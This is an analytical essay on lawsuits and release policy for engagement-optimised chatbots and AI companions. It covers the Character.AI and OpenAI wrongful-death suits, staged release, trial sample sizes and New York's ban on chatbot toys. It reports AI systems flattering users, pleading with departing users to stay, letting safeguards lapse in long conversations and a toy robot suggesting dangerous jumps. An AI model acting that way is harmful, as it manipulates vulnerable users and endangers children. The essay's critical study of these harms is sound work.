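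Warnings matter more when a safer design would spoil the product, as with a kitchen knife, which has to be sharp. Warnings can also shift blame to the user. News Decoder describes the case of Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer who sued a cigarette maker. A New Jersey jury held her responsible because the packets had carried warnings for many of the years she smoked. A chatbot company might similarly point to the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" when a user acts on a wrong answer.

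The main question in a lawsuit over attachment would be what a safer chatbot would look like and what it would cost. In Sewell Setzer's case, Character.AI could have changed the character's behaviour as well as displaying a notice. The maker of an app that pleads with departing users can hardly claim that it had no alternative, since the companion app Flourish never did this when De Freitas and colleagues tested it. Warmth in general is a harder case because it is part of what users want. Someone suing over it would have to show that the company could have made the chatbot safer without losing most of its value.

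Companies often reply that their software is a service, not a product. Under strict liability, a person hurt by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, users can still sue, but they usually have to prove negligence. Courts disagree about how to classify social media, according to National Law Review. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, whereas a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature was a product.

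### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her lawyers call the case the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company. She argued that the product was defectively designed, and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn families about the product's dangers.

The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the characters' words were protected speech and that Character.AI was not a product. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned features of its design. She also declined, at that stage, to rule that its output was speech.

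The ruling did not establish that Character.AI had done anything wrong, because a judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* notes that Character.AI and Google settled several chatbot lawsuits in early 2026. Garcia's was one of them, so her claims won't be tested at trial. Other families can cite the judge's reasoning, but it doesn't bind other courts. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a similar, ongoing dispute over whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI from a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack.

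### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argue that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it would show that OpenAI already had a safer design available.

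OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Adam had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

His earlier suffering makes it harder to establish what caused his death, but it doesn't settle the question, because a product can make an existing danger worse. The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that a safeguard worked as OpenAI intended, but also that the system kept detecting danger while the conversations continued. The family can argue that a referral, like a warning label, does not excuse a design that could reasonably have been safer.

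In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate the Raines' case with eleven others, so that one court could handle their shared questions. Adam's father opposed this. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a suit by Allan Brooks among the twelve. Lawyers for the families who wanted coordination, including Brooks's, allege that OpenAI fostered dependency through ChatGPT's memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability.

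The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product with design defects. The question is still open. In July, lawyers expected at least 50 suits, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the litigation could last for years.

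Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge upheld a verdict for a young woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' social media platforms as a child. The verdict should encourage the families because it shows that a jury can hold companies liable for that kind of harm, though it doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a product.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The states accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults in breach of consumer-protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with states in August. Consumer-protection laws generally cover services as well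 as products, and a state can usually enforce them without proving that a chatbot caused a particular person's death.

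## The case for releasing engagement-optimised assistants more slowly

A company can write a risk assessment in a week, but attachment can take months to develop. Some critics therefore want companies to release assistants more slowly, at least those designed or trained to hold people's attention. Their argument goes like this:

1. Engagement-optimised assistants lead some users to overtrust them or grow attached to them.
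2. Some of the resulting harm takes weeks or months to appear, so short tests miss it.
3. Once people have formed a bond with an assistant, correcting it hurts them.
4. A slower release would reveal the harm while few people were using the product.
5. The delay would cost less than the harm it prevented.

The argument for slower release could hold even if later corrections were painless, since people would still be harmed before them. It fails if a slower release wouldn't reveal the harm, or if the drawbacks of waiting outweigh the benefits.

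### Who wants slower releases

The most developed proposal would regulate AI companions like medicines. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, notes that American drug makers must show that a product is safe before selling it, while software makers usually don't have to. Regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, but Bernstein would have them consider its effect on health instead. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion stays within safety limits, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Companions already on the market would face recall. Bernstein reads proposed bans for minors as recalls, because a company could bring its product back after proving it safe.

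Other proposals overlap with this one. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls for independent safety testing before launch, long-term memory off by default and a ban on companions for under-18s. New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored a five-year pause on toys with built-in chatbots. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge a chatbot by months of use instead of single answers and treat patterns that create dependency as safety failures, though they don't ask for delay as such.

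### Are the effects serious enough?

The average effects measured so far are small or mixed. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warmer chatbot for a month were no worse off on standard questionnaires. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* predicts that companions will bring both risks and benefits, and calls the risks underexplored. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the psychosocial effects as unclear. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, accepts that children need effective protection but rejects the "online addiction" narrative and urges lawmakers not to rush.

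Bernstein is more confident than this evidence allows. The brief states that AI companions actively accelerate loneliness, but it relies partly on research that links heavy use to loneliness without showing which causes the other.

But the average effect can be near zero even if a few people are severely harmed. If 10 users in 10,000 each lost three standard deviations of wellbeing, a catastrophic decline, the average would fall by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for the British trial to detect. So the trials don't refute the argument for caution, because they don't rule out serious harm. That possibility is a reason to look for harm before a product reaches everyone, but not to assume it exists.

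A rule would also need a way to identify engagement-optimised assistants, since few companies will label their own products that way. A regulator could ask whether ratings, return visits or time spent influenced an assistant's training or the decision to launch it. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have qualified because such measures influenced both.

### Harm that short tests miss

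Relationships with chatbots change over weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports a study in which people who already had an AI companion talked to a new chatbot. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week the two views began to converge. A one-week test would have missed this change.

Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, interviewing them and collecting diaries over six months. Most had begun with practical tasks such as drafting emails and gradually moved on to personal matters. One noticed the change only after a conversation proved surprisingly upsetting, and said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". A study of 18 volunteers can't establish how common this shift is, but it does show how a test that gives people set tasks could miss it.

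A chatbot's safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation grows, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then break the company's rules many messages later. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports that a consumer group found a similar weakness in AI toys.

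Other harms appear quickly, so not every problem calls for a long trial.

| Effect | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Flattery makes people surer that they were right in a quarrel | After one conversation |
| Safeguards weaken | Late in long conversations |
| People see a new companion more as they see their own | From the third week |
| People become more inclined to think AI is conscious | After a month, but not after one conversation |
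| People spend less time with others | Not found after three weeks, unknown beyond that |

More time before release helps only if the company measures harm as well as approval. The April 2025 update is an example of a harm that appears quickly, since OpenAI saw the problem within about two days of the full release. OpenAI had missed the flattery in its small trial because it measured approval, and would also have missed it in a six-month trial with the same measure.

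### How many conversations, and how many months

Developers need to observe many conversations to detect a rare harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted on or adopted a false belief in 0.048% of Claude conversations. Suppose a new assistant has the same rate, its conversations are independent, and its developer can recognise every case. The chance of seeing no case in n conversations is then (1 − 0.00048)ⁿ, so the developer would need about 6,200 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

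One case tells the developer little, because the old version produces such cases too. The developer needs to compare the two versions, and wants a good chance of noticing if the new one is worse. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that a real difference of the chosen size would show up in four trials out of five. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

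conversations, where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one.

| What the developer wants to find | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| At least one case | 6,200 |
| A doubling, from 0.048% to 0.096% | 49,000 per group |
| A rise of a fifth, from 0.048% to 0.058% | 900,000 per group |

With 49,000 conversations in each group, the developer would compare about 24 cases with 47. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, each group would need about 117,000 conversations instead.

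These figures also assume that conversations are independent, but those from the same person are not. A man with a growing delusion may produce 20 alarming conversations in a month, while most users produce none. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 conversations each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the developer would need about 142,000 conversations per group, from 7,100 people. If ρ were 1, each person's 20 conversations would count as one, and the developer would need 49,000 people per group.

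A popular product can reach these sample sizes very quickly. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and split 1% of them equally between two versions in a test, each group would reach 49,000 in under three hours. An app with 2,000 conversations a day would need seven weeks, even if it tested all of them. But if a harm takes three months of use to develop, both companies would have to wait three months to see it, however many users they have.

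A developer looking for a harm that develops slowly gains little by releasing to everyone at once. Once a trial has enough people to detect the harm, adding users mostly increases the number who suffer it. The exception is a harm so rare that only a huge group would contain enough cases to detect.

### Learning by releasing

OpenAI takes a different view, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse and expected AI to become transformative in one sudden leap. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It argues that companies have to watch real use because theory and laboratory tests can't predict every problem, and that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI's earlier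 *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks, and lets governments regulate, "while the stakes are relatively low".

There is good evidence that release reveals things a trial would miss. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it had learned how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It also thinks real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. Vecchione and colleagues' participants came to use AI for emotional support through ordinary work, so a company that tested a writing assistant only on writing would have missed this use.

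Those who favour slower release reply that users then bear the risk of the experiment. Vecchione and colleagues obtained an ethics board's approval and each person's consent to study 18 people who already used chatbots. They also screened out anyone in acute distress and handed out a list of crisis services. OpenAI changed the personality of a product with 500 million weekly users and did not announce the change beforehand because it expected it to be subtle. Companies aren't expected to get users' consent before adding a button, but changing how a chatbot responds to people's doubts and anger is closer to what an ethics board exists to review.

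Gradual release also has to leave time for learning. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blog post about advanced AI in general, points out that OpenAI's argument for gradual release doesn't support moving at full speed. A company that took it literally would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. In a Fortune article on OpenAI's safety history (2025), AI governance researcher Robert Trager said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them.

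Although frequent small changes make sudden harms easy to trace, they make it hard to trace harms that develop slowly, as those from attachment can. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If a harm takes three months to develop, users will have moved to another version before it appears, and the company will struggle to tell which version caused it.

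Staged release and iterative deployment can be combined. OpenAI itself expects that it may limit some riskier systems to trusted users or controlled settings. In a staged release, a company opens a product to progressively larger groups of users and bases each expansion on the results of the last. Iterative deployment lacks this condition when a company releases to everyone and corrects problems afterwards.

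### Can companies simply undo a mistake?

Companies have more reason to delay a release that would be hard to reverse, and an assistant can become hard to withdraw once users grow attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether, 15 months after its first release, protests led the company to bring it back within days. There had been no campaign to keep an earlier, flattering update to GPT-4o, but OpenAI began reversing that update four days after it started to reach users, when few people can have grown attached to the new personality.

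One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study had spent months developing a romantic companion in ChatGPT. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he said the companion had been "lobotomized". He tried to rebuild her on another service and got "a xerox of a Xerox". Reversing a release after 15 months is therefore very different from reversing it after four days, which a company can do only if it finds the problem early.

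Changing course does the least harm before launch. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations, planned for December, and then postponed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, saying it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. Advisers had warned about unhealthy attachment. Because the mode had not launched, no user lost a companion they had bonded with through it.

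This shows that a company can wait, but it's weak evidence that companies will wait when waiting is expensive. Some investors thought adult mode offered little profit for the damage it could do to OpenAI's reputation, and the company already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. OpenAI might have gone ahead with a feature that brought in a tenth of its revenue, despite the same warnings.

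### Rivals, and people who have to wait

A company that delays a release may lose users to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's planned adult mode already had rivals, including Character.AI, Replika and the companions that xAI had added to its chatbot Grok, one of which was a highly sexualised anime character. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that OpenAI was "between a bit of a rock and a hard place" because users clearly wanted such products.

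The case for delay depends on how many users would switch to a rival's product and how much more harmful that product is. Suppose a careful company's companion would seriously harm 1 user in 1,000, and a rival's would harm 3 in 1,000. Withholding the careful company's product from a million people would prevent 1,000 cases of serious harm. But if more than a third of those people used the rival's product instead, it would cause more than 1,000 cases, and the delay would increase harm overall. If the two products were equally risky, the delay would reduce harm unless everyone switched.

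A careless company can't raise this objection, because its users might be safer with a competitor. A company also can't raise it for a feature that people weren't seeking elsewhere, such as a slightly warmer tone in a spreadsheet tool. The objection is strongest when a relatively safe developer faces high demand that others already meet.

Bernstein, by contrast, argues that if competition keeps any one company from being careful alone, a legal minimum should bind all of them, so that careful companies don't lose customers. This answers the objection for companies the law can reach. It doesn't help with foreign websites or models that people run on their own computers, and the people most determined to have a companion are the most likely to find one there.

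Delay also harms people whom the product would help. Vecchione and colleagues' participants often turned to chatbots because they couldn't get other support. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025. If such people have to wait for a safer product, they have very little support in the meantime.

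Users waiting for a new model can usually keep using the current one, so what they lose from a slower release depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose an update would reach 10 million people and has a 1 in 10 chance of doubling the rate of a serious harm over three months, from 1 in 2,000 users to 2 in 2,000. The developer could release it to everyone, or first give it to 50,000 people and compare them with 50,000 who keep the old version.

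| If the update is harmful | Extra people seriously harmed in three months |
|---|---|
| Released to all 10 million | 5,000 |
| Released to 50,000 in a trial | 25 |

The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Allowing for the 1 in 10 chance that the update is harmful, it would prevent about 400 cases on average. But nearly 10 million people would wait three months for the update, and nine times out of ten it would have been harmless. The delay looks worthwhile if the update makes the chatbot's voice more charming, but it could do far more harm than good if the update makes the chatbot better at recognising a heart attack.

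A rule that slowed every update would cause harm by delaying safety improvements. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer undesirable answers in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, so three more months of testing would have left users with the worse answers for that much longer. The case for delay is much stronger for changes that make an assistant more appealing than for changes that make it safer. When one update does both, the company can try to separate the changes and release the safety fix first.

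### Ways to go slower

"Slower" can mean several things, and each needs its own justification.

| Form | Evidence that would justify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longer trials | Effects that keep growing after the first weeks | The product may change before the trial ends |
| Release by age | Greater harm at some ages, and accurate age checks | Results from adults may not apply to teenagers |
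| Holding back memory or voice | A trial in which that feature increases dependence | The feature may also help or protect people |
| Preset stopping thresholds | A measure that reliably predicts harm | Companies may choose a measure that is easy to pass |
| A moratorium for minors | Likely serious harm, no adequate safeguard and little lost by waiting | A pause produces no evidence by itself |

**Longer trials.** No trial can prove that a companion meets Bernstein's requirement not to displace human relationships, because no trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero. A trial can only rule out an effect above a certain size. If a companion had no effect on time spent with friends, a company would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Any large developer could afford that. Finding rare disasters takes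 far more people, as the figures for false beliefs show.

Since assistants change every few weeks, a company could also keep some willing users on an older or less engaging version for a year while others receive each update. Comparing the two groups would show whether the updates together were making people more dependent, though not which update was responsible. However, volunteers may not be typical users. OpenAI, for example, plans to offer some updates early to users who opt in, and those users are probably more enthusiastic than most.

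A developer could release the assistant to adults first and to teenagers later. This protects teenagers while the company looks for problems, but good results in adults are weak evidence that the product is safe for teenagers. The company would first need to run a smaller, supervised study of teenagers with their parents' consent. It would also need to identify which users are teenagers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's age prediction for adult mode was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to a million users under 18, about 100,000 of them would get the adult version.

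**Holding back memory or voice.** A developer can release a plain assistant first and add the features that might deepen attachment one at a time. The right evidence would come from a trial with four groups: text without memory, text with memory, voice without memory and voice with memory. This would test both features on the same people and show whether they are worse together. The April 2025 update showed that combined effects matter. If memory raised dependence only in voice conversations, the company could keep it for text, where it is useful for remembering an allergy or a project.

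A company should decide what result would stop a release before it sees any results. Otherwise it can find a reason to continue, as OpenAI did when it gave good ratings more weight than its testers' unease. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests grade single answers, so a threshold based on them could catch a chatbot that urges people to drop their friends, but not a slow change in its users.

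A threshold for slow harm would have to measure effects on users rather than the quality of the assistant's answers. For example, a company could commit to pausing a release if users of the new version were 50% more likely than users of the old one to report that they had tried and failed to cut down. The company would also have to decide in advance how often to check the results. If it checks ten times, each time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so it needs a stricter limit at each check. An outside body should hold the written threshold so that the company cannot quietly change it.

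New York has adopted a five-year moratorium on internet-connected toys that hold conversations with children, such as the talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots described in *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the ban on 24 November 2026, and it takes effect 90 days later. Companies that make, distribute or sell the toys in the state can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. In tests cited by Hochul's office, some toys discussed sex in detail, suggested where to find matches or acted upset when a child had to leave.

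*Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2026) describes another test, of a robot called Miko. The tester, posing as a child who liked jumping off a bunk bed, asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, a roof or a window, and reminded the tester to be safe.

A short test found that failure, and the toy's maker could probably fix it in well under five years. The better reason for a long pause is the possible effect on how small children learn to get along with people, which no short test can measure. Gounardes argues that children under five can't tell AI from humans. If so, they lack even the limited protection that this knowledge gives adults. Waiting would also do little harm, since a child without a talking bear still has other toys.

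The bill assigns a task force of state agencies to study whether the toys are harmful, since the ban itself won't show this. An early version published by the New York State Senate would have had it examine the toys' business model too, including whether they push children towards subscriptions. Lawmakers can then extend the ban, or allow the toys with or without new rules. Without research on the toys' effects, they will know little more in 2032 than they do now. Many families will already own the toys when the ban starts, after Christmas, and researchers could follow those children if their parents agreed.

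The case for keeping all minors away from all chatbots is much weaker. A 16-year-old may use one for chemistry homework, and the Business Council calls such tools "increasingly essential", as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. To justify a total ban, legislators would need evidence that even restricted chatbots seriously harm teenagers, and that a ban wouldn't just move them to unrestricted products.
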